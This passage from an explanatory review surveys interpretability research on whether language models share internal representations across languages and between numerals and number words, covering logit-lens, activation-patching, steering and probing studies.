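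The shared tokens need not have the same meaning in both languages. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) varied which tokens two languages shared in models that predict the next token. The models' embeddings captured relations of meaning between the languages much better with any kind of overlap than with none.

Mixing translations into the text may have less effect than the experiment with twins suggests. When Gaber and colleagues replaced some words in English and Arabic documents with their translations, knowledge of the invented facts still hardly transferred between the languages (the score was 2.2%). The experiment with twins mixed them at every position of every sentence, and its languages had the same grammar.

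Unlike complete clones, French and English share many names, punctuation marks and digits, so *sept* and "seven" can both occur near the same token, "7".

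## Do words in different languages reach the same internal state?

Cloned languages are artificial, so researchers have also looked inside models trained on web text to see whether words like French *fleur* and English "flower" lead to the same internal state. Unless stated otherwise, the models in this section learned only from text, including, for a few, extra training on written instructions.

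### English words in the middle layers

Meta trained Llama 2, a family of models released in 2023, on text that was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, but the models can still translate French words into Chinese. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens between the French input and the Chinese output.

To turn its last internal state *h* into predictions, a model uses an output vector *u*ₜ for every token *t* and calculates

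P(*t*) = exp(*u*ₜ·*h*) / Σₛ exp(*u*ₛ·*h*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. The *logit lens*, a method that nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same formula to states from earlier layers. It gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

Wendler and colleagues gave the model four words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word, such as *fleur*, without its translation. For *fleur*, the correct next token was 花, "flower". They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so they could read the probability of each version directly from the lens.

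In the largest Llama 2 model, which has 80 layers, the lens gave nearly equal probabilities to all 32,000 tokens for the first 40 layers. From about layer 41 to layer 70, it favoured the English word, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became more probable than the English one only in the last ten layers. The two smaller Llama 2 models showed the same pattern. It also appeared when the models had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, and when the output language was German, French or Russian. The English phase was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word. When that word was Chinese, its probability rose at least as early as that of its English equivalent.

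### English, or concepts that lean towards English?

One explanation is that Llama 2 translates *fleur* into English and then translates "flower" into Chinese, using English as a *pivot* language. The other is that the middle layers hold a state for the concept itself, and that this state is closer to the output vector for "flower" than to the one for 花 because the training data contained much more English than Chinese.

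The logit lens can't show which of these explanations is right. Its formula turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. If "flower" scores two points more than 花, for instance, it comes out about 7.4 times as likely. The lens also misses any part of the state that doesn't affect the scores. Wendler and colleagues therefore measured how closely the states lined up with output vectors in general, on a scale where a typical output vector would itself be at about 100%. States in the middle layers were at around 20%, and the figure rose to 30% just as the Chinese word took over. So most of a middle-layer state was not a prediction of any particular word. The researchers concluded that the model works with concepts biased towards English, and that English is a pivot only in this looser sense. The measurement doesn't quite establish this, because the rest of the state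 could contain many things besides a concept, such as the context or the instruction to write Chinese.

Both explanations are still current. *LinguaMap* (2026), a paper on the layers where models handle different languages, sums up the evidence as an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon and counts Wendler and colleagues' work as support for it.

If the lean towards English comes from the training data, a model trained mostly on another language should lean towards that language. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested this on Wikipedia sentences. The middle layers of the mostly English Llama models leaned towards English when the text was Chinese, while those of Baichuan 2, a mostly Chinese model, leaned towards Chinese when the text was English. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) describes similar findings for two models built for Japanese, which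 defaulted to their dominant training language instead of English.

The most informative case is BLOOM, whose training text was more evenly divided among languages. The logit lens showed no dominant language in its middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Yet when Wu and colleagues compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations, BLOOM's middle-layer states were more similar for translations than for unrelated sentences, as in the other models. A model can therefore have similar states for two languages even when the tokens nearest to those states are not words in either language.

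Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, give a further reason for caution about the pivot. They applied different probes to the same states in up to 12 models:

- The logit lens, which tests what text the model would produce from a state.
- The *tuned lens*, which first adjusts the state with a transformation trained to predict the last layer's state.
- A statistical model that groups the states for each language into a cluster and estimates which cluster a new state belongs to.

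The methods gave systematically different answers. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens found much more English than the clusters did, especially in models with moderate ability in many languages, such as Llama 3.1. The tuned lens favoured the language of the question, but this may be an effect of its training, which steers every state towards the final output. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for that reason. English competed strongly in Llama 2, less strongly in Aya 23 (trained to be multilingual) and least in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three.

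Bayazit and colleagues could not determine which probe was right, because there is no independent record of which language, if any, a state is "in". But their results show that finding English with the logit lens is poor evidence that the model literally translates into English.

Some systems do use English as a literal pivot in their written output. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes tool-using agents that translate a task into English, plan in English and then answer. Three of the four models tested relied heavily on this habit. After adjusting for differences in length, the researchers found that removing the translation tool made these three behave less consistently across languages. An agent may well translate into English because it gets better results that way, whatever its internal states are like.

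### Moving a concept from one translation to another

The logit lens only reads a model's internal states, but *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used activation patching to change them, mainly in the 32-layer version of Llama 2.

They ran the model on two prompts, each with five solved examples. One asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They then copied the state at the end of the German–Italian prompt into the same place in the French–Chinese prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded what the model wrote. Averaged over 200 pairs of prompts with various words, the result depended on the layer:

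| Layer of the copied state | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying the state at the end of the prompt from an early layer changed nothing, because it did not yet contain anything specific to the translation. From about layer 12, the state contained the output language. Copying it then replaced "write Chinese" with "write Italian", but the model still got the concept from the French word for "lemon" in a later layer. From about layer 16, the state also contained the concept, so copying it also replaced "lemon" with "book".

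The model therefore determines the language and the concept at different times, which fits two hypotheses. Concepts and languages may be independent, so that the model finds the concept and then expresses it in whatever language is required. Or each concept may be tied to a language, so that the model has a state for "book in German" and a separate procedure for translating it into every other language.

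On the independent hypothesis, the state for a word can be written as

*z* = *z*_concept + *z*_language

where the two parts lie in perpendicular sets of directions and can vary separately. The entangled hypothesis rules out any such division.

Dumas and colleagues first checked that they could change the concept while keeping the output language. They replaced the state at the French word for "lemon" with the state at the German word for "book", from a given layer onwards. The model output the Chinese word for "book" if the replacement started no later than about layer 15. In later layers, the information about the original word had already reached the end of the prompt. Both hypotheses predict this result, since a model with entangled concepts could have translated from German to Chinese.

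### Averaging over languages

To separate the hypotheses, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over five translation prompts. The input words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the required outputs were in Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If the states for *k* languages share the same concept part, their average is

*z*_concept + (1/*k*) Σ *z*_language

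and the concept survives intact. If concepts are entangled with languages, the average should be a blend of five different things that no translation procedure was made for.

When Dumas and colleagues put the average into the French–Chinese prompt, the probability of the right Chinese word was higher than with a state from a single language. They show the increase in graphs without giving a figure, but entangled concepts should have caused a decrease. The same improvement appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. Averaging over different example words within a single pair of languages did not help, so the benefit came from combining languages and not just from smoothing out noise. The researchers compare it to a majority vote, in which languages where the model recognises the word correctly make up for those where it doesn't.

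Two problems weaken the result a little. Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so the average included a state that came from the Chinese word itself. Averaging might also work with entangled states. If each language used its own directions, the average would contain a weak copy of each of the five states, and five translation procedures could each add some support for the same Chinese word. But it would be surprising if five weak copies worked better than one at full strength.

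Dumas and colleagues also tested whether the averaged state worked outside translation. They gave the model a list of words with definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", followed by a word with no definition. They then replaced that word's state with the averaged state for another concept, and the model defined that other concept.

The researchers scored the definitions by using a separate program to turn them into vectors, then comparing these with the vectors for definitions from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. Definitions the model wrote from the averaged state scored at least as well as those it wrote when it saw the word itself. Scores were similar whether the states came from translation prompts or from other definition prompts. This is stronger evidence than translation alone, because a memorised list of translations contains no definitions.

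For these words, Llama 2 passes the test of common cause fairly well. One state, taken from words in several languages, determines what the model writes in another language and for another task. But the experiments covered only simple concepts that can be pictured, like "book" and "lemon". They didn't cover numbers or concepts that belong to one language, such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. Dumas and colleagues allow that concepts and languages may be entangled in subtler ways. These models were also trained on ordinary web text that contained translations, so the experiments don't show what a model could learn from several languages without translations between them.

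### How early the shared states appear

A model might begin with separate states for each language and merge them later. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in EuroLLM, a small model with 1.7 billion weights, using copies from 26 stages of its training. The training covered 4 trillion tokens, and for most of it about half the tokens were English. Its developers deliberately included translations in the text.

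They repeated the averaging experiment with 398 nouns and a stricter choice of languages. The average never included English or either language of the translation they altered. When the model was translating from French to English, for example, they averaged over all 42 translations among seven other languages. This fixes the problem with Chinese in the earlier design. They also required the whole word to be right, because different words, such as "organ" and "organizer", may begin with the same token.

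For most pairs of languages, the model produced the intended word from the averaged state at least as often as it did in normal translation. This was already true early in training. The states improved later, but there was no long initial period in which the model had only separate states for each language. Experiments on Apertus and OLMo 2, a mainly English model, gave some support for this.

Körner and colleagues also tried a state from a prompt that repeated an English word. If English were the pivot, this state should have worked best. It did at first when the output was English, but for Chinese and Russian output it was no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. This kind of causal test seems more trustworthy than reading English words through the logit lens.

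They then had native speakers check the model's answers, and found that some of the apparent improvement was a change in behaviour. French *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". The model normally translated it as "avocado", but the averaged state made it write "attorney", the answer in the dataset. Averaging over many languages had removed the ambiguity, since few other languages use one word for both. The model also tended to copy French *tour* unchanged into English, but wrote "tower" with the averaged state. In both cases, the model already had the translation but had not used it.

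Some of the gain that Dumas and colleagues found may have the same cause. Their argument would still hold, because it depends only on averaging not making performance worse.

The wrong answers were often close in meaning or topic to the right ones. The model might write "dress" for "skirt", or "arrow" for "archer". The test of common cause requires more than a related answer, so a shared state that produced "eight" for *sept* ("seven") would fail it.

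### Shared features and steering

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal state instead of replacing the whole state. The study, from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used *features*, which are components of a model's internal activity that tend to become active for one kind of content. A second network is trained to separate these features out.

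Anthropic reports in a summary that when its researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and for opposites became active. It reports shared features across English, French and Chinese, and describes them as a sign of "a degree of conceptual universality". The question helps to separate concepts from words, because the model must combine two ideas to answer it and cannot just look up a translation. But this is a single example from a commercial model that Anthropic also trained with reinforcement learning, so it does not show what a model can learn from text alone.

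*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) used related methods on models trained for the study on different mixtures of languages. These models had nearly identical representations across languages and converted them into a particular language in the later layers. The paper calls this evidence for a "pivot language", which shows how loosely people use the term, since a state that all languages share equally is not in any one of them.

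Wu and colleagues tested whether a direction shared across languages affects what a model writes. They subtracted Llama 3's middle-layer state for "Bad" from its state for "Good" and added the difference to the model's states at the start of a Spanish or Chinese text. The continuation became more positive, or more negative if they reversed the subtraction. The English words worked about as well as *bueno* and *malo* did for Spanish and their equivalents did for Chinese. The text usually remained fluent and relevant.

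Wu and colleagues found a similar effect between English and computer code. In Python, `range(8)` counts from 0 to 7, and a programmer can also include the starting point, as in `range(0, 8)`. They took 159 places where the original program gave only the end point, then added the output vector for the English word "start" to Llama 2's state and subtracted the one for "end". With a strong enough intervention, the model wrote the longer form in up to 67% of cases.

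The steering experiments are less specific than patching a concept, because good and bad are very general properties. A model could represent them the same way in two languages and still represent "book" or "lemon" differently in each. But the experiments do confirm that the similarities between states affect the model's output, since changing the state with words from one language changes what the model writes in another.

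### Heads that copy meanings

Most of these experiments compare languages, but the same question applies to synonyms within one language, such as "lawyer" and "attorney". Some of the best evidence on synonyms comes from research on how models copy text.

An attention step consists of several *heads* that work in parallel. Researchers already knew of heads that copy text token by token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found others that copy whole words. They studied OLMo 2, Pythia and two Llama models, each with about 7 or 8 billion weights.

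To find these heads, they used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which Llama 2 splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They had the model read a sequence that ended with the word, then repeated the sequence but stopped just before "w". At that point, a head that copies one token at a time should help predict "w", while a head that carries the whole word should already help predict "ax". They copied each head's output at that point into another run and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose. The heads with the largest effect tended to attend to the last token of a word, where models usually store information about the whole word.

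Feucht and colleagues then disabled the heads by replacing their outputs with averages from unrelated text. The model had to continue a list of ten words with another list containing their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama 2, the effects were clearly different:

| Task | Word-copying heads disabled | Token-copying heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
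| Copying random tokens | Little effect | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The model could still copy English words under both interventions because it could use either route. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 behaved much like Llama 2, but the results for Pythia's token-copying heads were less clear. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama 2 paraphrased sentences when repeating them, for example changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama 3 rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form with the same meaning. Storing only labels would not explain these substitutions.

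They also copied the outputs of the word-copying heads from a Spanish–Italian translation into a Japanese–Chinese one. The model then wrote the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Another group of heads carries information about the task. Copying their outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model translate the German word into English instead of Russian. The model therefore processes meaning and language partly in different components, which supports Dumas and colleagues' conclusion by a different method.

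The evidence for synonyms is less direct. The same heads help with synonyms and translations, but they also help with antonyms, and "hot" and "cold" are different concepts. The heads must therefore carry information about meaning that later layers can use in several ways. To show that "lawyer" and "attorney" produce interchangeable states, a researcher would have to copy the heads' outputs from one synonym to the other and check that nothing changed except the choice of word. Feucht and colleagues did this kind of swap only between languages.

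### What remains specific to a language

According to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, models contain individual neurons that respond mainly to one language, and in newer models such as Llama 3.1, most of these are in the later layers. This fits the general pattern, in which languages share the most in the middle layers and the last layers produce words in a particular language. One exception is OLMo 2, where Bayazit and colleagues found clearly separate clusters for different languages through nearly all the layers.

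Words from different languages can form separate clusters inside a model and still share concepts, as long as the vector for "seven" differs from the vector for *sept* in the same way that "book" differs from *livre*. Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, tested something close to this in ten models and six languages. They took a vector for each concept from each language and checked whether the nearest vector in the other language belonged to the same concept, before and after aligning the languages with a linear transformation. In sufficiently large models, such a transformation could match concepts across languages. It worked best for abstract concepts and for languages with similar structure.

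The need for a transformation suggests that some of the sharing consists of similar patterns in different places, as in the cloned languages. The languages were also harder to align with a linear transformation when the vectors came from words in a prompt than when they came from words alone. Context can therefore disturb a match that the model has learned.

How a model represents words in one language can depend on the other languages it learns. For *Double Trouble* (2026), researchers trained 40 small models that differed only in their random starting points and the language they learned alongside English. The second language changed where English concepts lay in relation to others, and the differences remained after the researchers had aligned the models. The models' English was therefore not independent of the second language. The result also counts against a perfectly neutral set of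 concepts shared by every language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) similarly summarises the wider literature as evidence for structure that languages share only in part.

Translation is worse for languages with little training text. EuroLLM's training text contained no Swahili or Welsh, and the model mostly failed to translate words from or into either. It also contained no Cantonese, but the model handled Cantonese fairly well, probably because it is similar to Mandarin. Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian each made up 3% of the text or less. Translation into and out of these languages improved noticeably in the last tenth of training, when the developers added translations between many languages. Earlier translations in the training text had been mainly to or from English. Körner and colleagues think the new translations helped, although the developers also added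 more books and other high-quality text in that period.

Patching can compensate for some of this. When Körner and colleagues gave the model a Swahili word to translate into English and replaced its state with an average from other languages, the model could often write the intended English word. In those cases, the model could express the concept but had not reached it from the Swahili word. The averaged states helped most when the output language was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian, and uncommon words still often came out wrong. For the rarest words, translations from French and Spanish into English were better without the patch.

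## Do numerals and number words share a representation?

The patching experiments on Llama 2 and EuroLLM used nouns such as "book", whose translations can differ slightly in meaning. Numbers allow a stricter test, because a number's names all mean exactly the same thing and the answers are easy to check. Seven also has properties that its written forms lack, such as being odd, prime and one less than eight. A researcher can therefore check whether a model has learned about the number or only about the characters people write for it.

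### How tokenizers split numbers

A model's tokenizer affects what the model has to learn about digits. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) show in *1,729 vs. १७२९* that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 use tokens of up to three digits, while Gemini 2.5 Pro uses a separate token for each digit. So GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "1234" into "123" and "4", but splits "1,234" into "1", a comma and "234". Gemini's tokenizer separates the four digits in both cases.

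A model with three-digit tokens usually has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. It receives 331 and 332 as unrelated inputs, just like "7" and "seven", so it has to learn that they differ by one, and even that both begin with "33". A model with one-digit tokens can detect shared digits from the start, but it has to combine several tokens to determine the size of a longer number.

### Numbers as waves

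*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) studied eight text-trained models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All have a single token for each number from 0 to 999. As the numbers increase, the values in their embeddings rise and fall in regular waves.

Waves can encode a number in the way a set of clocks could. The clocks might have 2, 5 and 10 steps, for example, each with one hand that moves one step per unit. For the number *n*, the hand on a clock with *T* steps is at an angle of 360° × *n*/*T*. An embedding can record this angle as two values, its sine and cosine, each of which traces a wave as *n* increases.

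| Number | 2-step clock | 5-step clock | 10-step clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 180° | 144° | 252° |
| 8 | 0° | 216° | 288° |
| 12 | 0° | 144° | 72° |
| 17 | 180° | 144° | 252° |

The 10-step clock is enough to identify the last digit, but the others make the code more robust. For example, 7 and 8 are close together on the 10-step clock but opposite each other on the 2-step clock. 7 and 17 are at the same position on all three clocks, so the code also needs slower waves. On a clock with 100 steps, 7 is at about 25° and 17 at about 61°.

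Waves also make addition easy, because you can add numbers by adding their angles. On the 10-step clock, 7 + 8 gives 252° + 288° = 540°, the same position as 180°. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. Štefánik and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models used this kind of trigonometry to add.

When the researchers ranked the waves in each model by strength, all eight models had the same 63 at the top. Other tokens that the models share showed no such agreement. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest set on which all the models agreed, which partly explains the perfect score but not the contrast with other tokens. The pattern of distances between numbers was also similar across model families, although some Phi models matched the others less well. The number embeddings of different families therefore have nearly the same structure, but one model could not use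 another's embeddings without converting them.

The waves persist beyond the embeddings. A probe designed to detect them could read numbers from the internal states of six models as they processed texts on subjects such as medicine and cooking. In most cases it was more than 90% accurate, even for numbers it had not seen in training, and it did worst in the first and last layers. When a model made a mistake in multiplication or division, the researchers could sometimes correct it by pushing the model's internal state towards the wave pattern for the right answer. At best, this fixed 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. These figures are upper limits because the researchers tuned the strength of the push separately for each case, but the corrections show that the waves affect what a model writes.

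Nearly all of this evidence concerns digits. In one small experiment, the researchers trained a probe on the words "one" to "ten", leaving out one word at a time. Depending on the model, it typically identified five to eight of the ten words, compared with about one by guessing. Number words therefore seem to have some wave-like order. But this probe learned from words alone, so the result doesn't show whether the waves for "seven" match those for "7". A probe trained on digits and tested on words would be more informative.

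### Numbers or strings of digits?

A numeral such as 911 can be read as a quantity or just as a string of digits, and *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* measures how far models blend the two. The researchers asked six models released in 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had also learned from images. The other four (two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral) take in only text, although their developers had trained them further to follow instructions.

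They compared the ratings with two measures. *Edit distance* counts how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The numerical measure reflects the fact that people distinguish small numbers more finely than large ones. For positive numbers *x* and *y*, it is

*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − exp(−|log *x* − log *y*|)

which amounts to 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The numbers 331 and 231 are one edit apart and have a numerical distance of about 0.30. By contrast, 331 and 357 are two edits apart, but their numerical distance is only about 0.07.

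Numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and both together 73%. (The separate figures add up to more than 73% because numbers close in size often share digits.) When the researchers labelled the numbers as integers by writing int(331), the share explained by edit distance fell to about 16%, so spelling still had some influence. Labelling them as strings, with str(331), raised the share to 31%.

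Spelling also had more influence in less familiar notations. When the researchers wrote the same numbers in base 4, edit distance explained more of the ratings from GPT-4o and the larger Llama model than numerical distance did. In base 10, numerical distance had explained more for both models.

These ratings may not be mistakes. Someone asked how similar 331 and 231 are might reasonably mention that both end in 31. The researchers therefore set a task in which only size matters. The target concentration of a compound was, for example, 331 parts per million, and the model had to choose the closer of two test tubes, one with 231 and the other with 357. The right choice is 357, which is 26 away, but 231 shares more digits with the target.

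| Model | Wrong choices, three digits | Wrong choices, five digits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |

GPT-4o had the lowest error rate of the six models, and the smaller Llama had the highest. On five-digit numbers, which take up more than one token, the smaller Llama did hardly better than guessing.

The ratings did not predict these errors. Edit distance explained 36% of the variance in GPT-4o's ratings but only 11% in those of Llama 3.1 70B, although GPT-4o made far fewer wrong choices. A model can therefore be sensitive to spelling and still judge size well. A competent model needs both abilities, since it may have to compare quantities or copy a telephone number.

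Spelling can also complicate the search for a number line inside a model. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) reduced the internal states for numbers of very different sizes to positions on a single line and measured how well the order was preserved. In Llama 2, which learned only from text, the rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 means perfect order. But larger numbers have more digits, so the researchers repeated the test with random letter strings of matching lengths. The correlation for letters was 0.45 in Llama 2 but 0.89 in Mistral, close to Mistral's 0.96 for numbers. Some of the apparent number line may therefore reflect only length.

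### Digits against words

Fewer studies compare digits with number words directly. *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2020), an early study, found that models were worse at judging the size of numbers written as words than at recognising whether the words were grammatical.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) come closest to testing this question in *The Representational Geometry of Number*. They recorded internal states for the numbers 1 to 9, as digits and as English words, in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, all trained only on text. The input sentences used the numbers for different purposes, such as counting apples, adding or naming the next number.

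They started from a 2023 study in which Shah and colleagues examined language models' embeddings. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the similarities between embeddings followed patterns known from human reaction times. Embeddings were more similar for numbers that were closer together and, at the same distance, for larger numbers. The 2026 study found much the same in internal states, although one of the patterns was less consistent in Qwen2.5-Math.

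In a two-dimensional map of BERT's states, digits and words occupied separate regions, but the numbers kept their order within each region and the two arrangements looked alike. Hu and colleagues concluded that the two notations share the relations among numbers but not the representations themselves. The result resembles that for the cloned languages, where a model learned the same pattern twice without matching the two copies. However, reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can create or hide gaps, and most of the study's numerical measures used only digits, so the claim about words rests largely on how the maps look.

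The study's result on odd and even numbers is hard to interpret because its sentences named the property before the number, as in "The set of odd numbers includes three". Attention could have carried information from "odd" to the state for "three" even if the model had not learned that three is odd. In Qwen2.5-Math, the direction that separated odd from even was almost perpendicular to the direction for size, at 88.8°, and digits and words fell on the same sides. Because being odd is a property of the number and not of its spelling, this would be stronger evidence of a shared representation if the sentences had not named the property first.

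Wu and colleagues compared the states for whole sums in Llama, Baichuan 2 and BLOOM. The state for "5+3" was most similar to that for its exact translation, "five plus three". It was also more similar to the state for "two plus six" than to states for sums with other results. Since "5+3" and "two plus six" have no number in common, this similarity must involve more than a word-for-word match. But it may reflect rough size rather than the exact value, because sums with the same result also tend to be similar in size, and the comparison included many sums with much larger results. To show that a model represents eight specifically, the researchers would have to compare sums that make eight with sums that make seven or nine.

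They also used the logit lens to track how Llama 3 completes equations such as "8=5+". The lens gave similar probabilities to the digit and the English word for the missing number until about layer 25 of 32, after which the digit became more probable. This resembles the late switch from English to Chinese in translation, and it is limited as evidence in the same ways.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, emphasise the separation between representations. They gave three text-based models equations such as "3*1-2=?" and the same equations in words. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states perfectly distinguished the two notations from each other. It also distinguished both perfectly from ordinary language, including questions with numerical answers, such as one asking for the atomic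 number of hydrogen.

Like the separate clusters for different languages, this doesn't rule out a shared representation, because the classifier would need only a single direction that marks the notation. The researchers note that they didn't test whether the separation affects what the models do.

### The same digits in scientific notation

Models can also have trouble comparing numbers written in two different digit notations. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, for example 5.7 × 10² or 580. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. With mixed notation, seven models with 7 to 8 billion weights were right 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4.1, a larger model that had also learned from images, scored 94%.

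The small models often failed to name the larger number, but a probe could identify it from their internal states with 94% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model. Llama 2 and Mistral, which had learned only from text, almost always named the second number whatever its size, yet the probe was right 98% and 96% of the time on their states. After further training on such comparisons, the seven models' average score rose from 57% to 92%.

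Other probes estimated the size of each number from Mistral's states. One trained on both notations was almost perfect, but this is weak evidence for a shared code, because a probe can combine separate directions for the two notations. Testing a probe on a notation it was not trained on gives better evidence. On a logarithmic scale, a probe trained on plain numbers explained 56% of the variance in the size of numbers in scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation explained 34% for plain numbers. This suggests that Mistral represents size in partly the same way in both notations. Yuchi and colleagues did not change the states to test whether the model uses the information the probes found.

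### Reading other digits and number systems

Many scripts have their own digits. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, 1,729 is written १७२९. The digits combine by the same rules, so a model that can match the ten symbols with ordinary digits has everything it needs to calculate with them.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with ordinary digits and 20 other scripts. They report detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also trained on images, and for Llama 3.3, a text model further trained on instructions. The four models correctly converted between 77% and 92% of the numbers into ordinary digits, but their accuracy in calculations was about 66% to 87% lower with the unfamiliar digits than with ordinary ones. In a later statistical analysis that excluded Gemini, accuracy was still lower for all the unfamiliar scripts after the researchers adjusted for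 the number of tokens per digit.

The models could often say what the digits meant but failed to use that knowledge in a sum. Putting a list of matching digits in the prompt helped more than any other change the researchers tried, although the models could usually have produced most of that list themselves. Translating the word for the operation, such as "plus", into a language that uses the script also helped. Some errors may have come from writing the answer rather than calculating it, because the researchers required exact matches and had to adjust the models' settings to help them produce rare digits.

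Models also sometimes failed to read the digits themselves. Claude converted only 7% of the numbers in Osmanya, a script for Somali, and several models mistook it for Osage, an unrelated script from North America. Neither Osmanya nor Balinese digits appeared in the researchers' samples of web text, but all four models converted at least 97% of the Balinese numbers, so rarity alone can't explain the failures.

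Alhumud, Alhammadi and Khan (2026) tested 71 models with various kinds of training in *ArabicNumBench*, using Western digits and the Eastern digits common in much of the Arab world, where ٧ is 7. Their abstract gives scores from 14% to 99% across models and prompts, although one table includes a score of 0%. The low scores mostly seem to reflect the form of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29% without examples, 99% with three examples, and 30% with three examples that included reasoning. It must have been able to read the digits to score 99%, and changing the prompt is very unlikely to have removed that ability.

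The scoring program looked for set phrases in each answer and, if it found none, often took the last number, so it could mark a correct reading as wrong. On average, the models scored 29% without examples and 74% with them. Alhumud and colleagues don't give separate results for the two sets of digits, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether models read one set better than the other.

Number words pose a different problem because they often leave the arithmetic unstated. French for 97 is *quatre-vingt-dix-sept*, literally "four-twenty-ten-seven", and a reader has to know that this means 4 × 20 + 10 + 7. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles that require working out such rules in unfamiliar number systems. People can learn to solve these puzzles, but the models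 could not solve them consistently unless the puzzles wrote the operations with familiar symbols, as in "twenty + three".

These puzzles test whether a model can learn a new notation from a few examples, which is harder than connecting notations it has seen many times. A model that failed every puzzle could therefore still have one representation for "7" and "seven". *LastWords* (2026) points out that a model may see thousands of examples of how to read numbers in English, whereas people learn the basic words, practise counting and see a few larger numbers.

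### Which of the four tests do numbers pass?

Large models pass the recognition test for common notations and for most of the rarer digits. Their failures with a script like Osmanya don't show whether they have a concept of seven, because a person who never learned Roman numerals can still have that concept.

The evidence on substitution is incomplete. A model that gets a sum right in ordinary digits but wrong in Devanagari digits has failed to treat the two as interchangeable in arithmetic. However, these studies don't test whether models also reject swaps inside quotation marks. The effect of labelling numbers as integers or strings suggests that models can partly separate a number from its written form.

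The sums in other scripts and the comparisons with scientific notation show that a model may use one notation well and still fail to apply the same skill to another. The failures are worst where text contains few examples. "7" and "seven" are far more common, so they may not cause the same trouble, but none of these studies taught a model something new about "7" and then asked it about "seven".

The evidence is weakest that the same representation produces a model's answers for both numerals and number words. Štefánik and colleagues changed a model's answers by changing wave patterns, but only for numbers in digits. The studies that compared digits with words found similar arrangements but did not test whether changing the states would change the answers. A direct test would take a sum in digits, such as 8 + 5, replace the state for 8 with the state for "seven", and check whether the answer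 changes from 13 to 12. With the state for "nine", the answer should change to 14 if the representation is shared.

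## Do models carry what they know from one wording to another?

The transfer test checks whether a system can use what it learned under one expression when it is given another. Researchers have mostly run it by asking models for the same fact about a person, place or company in different words or languages. These experiments need only a model's answers, so they can include commercial systems whose internal states outsiders cannot examine.

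### Two versions of one question

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, asked simple factual questions of a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so their results describe an older model. It took in only text, though OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train it on people's ratings of its answers. The researchers had the model itself paraphrase the questions in English or translate them into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, and then asked it the new versions. *Consistency* is the share of questions for which the model's answers to the original and new versions match.

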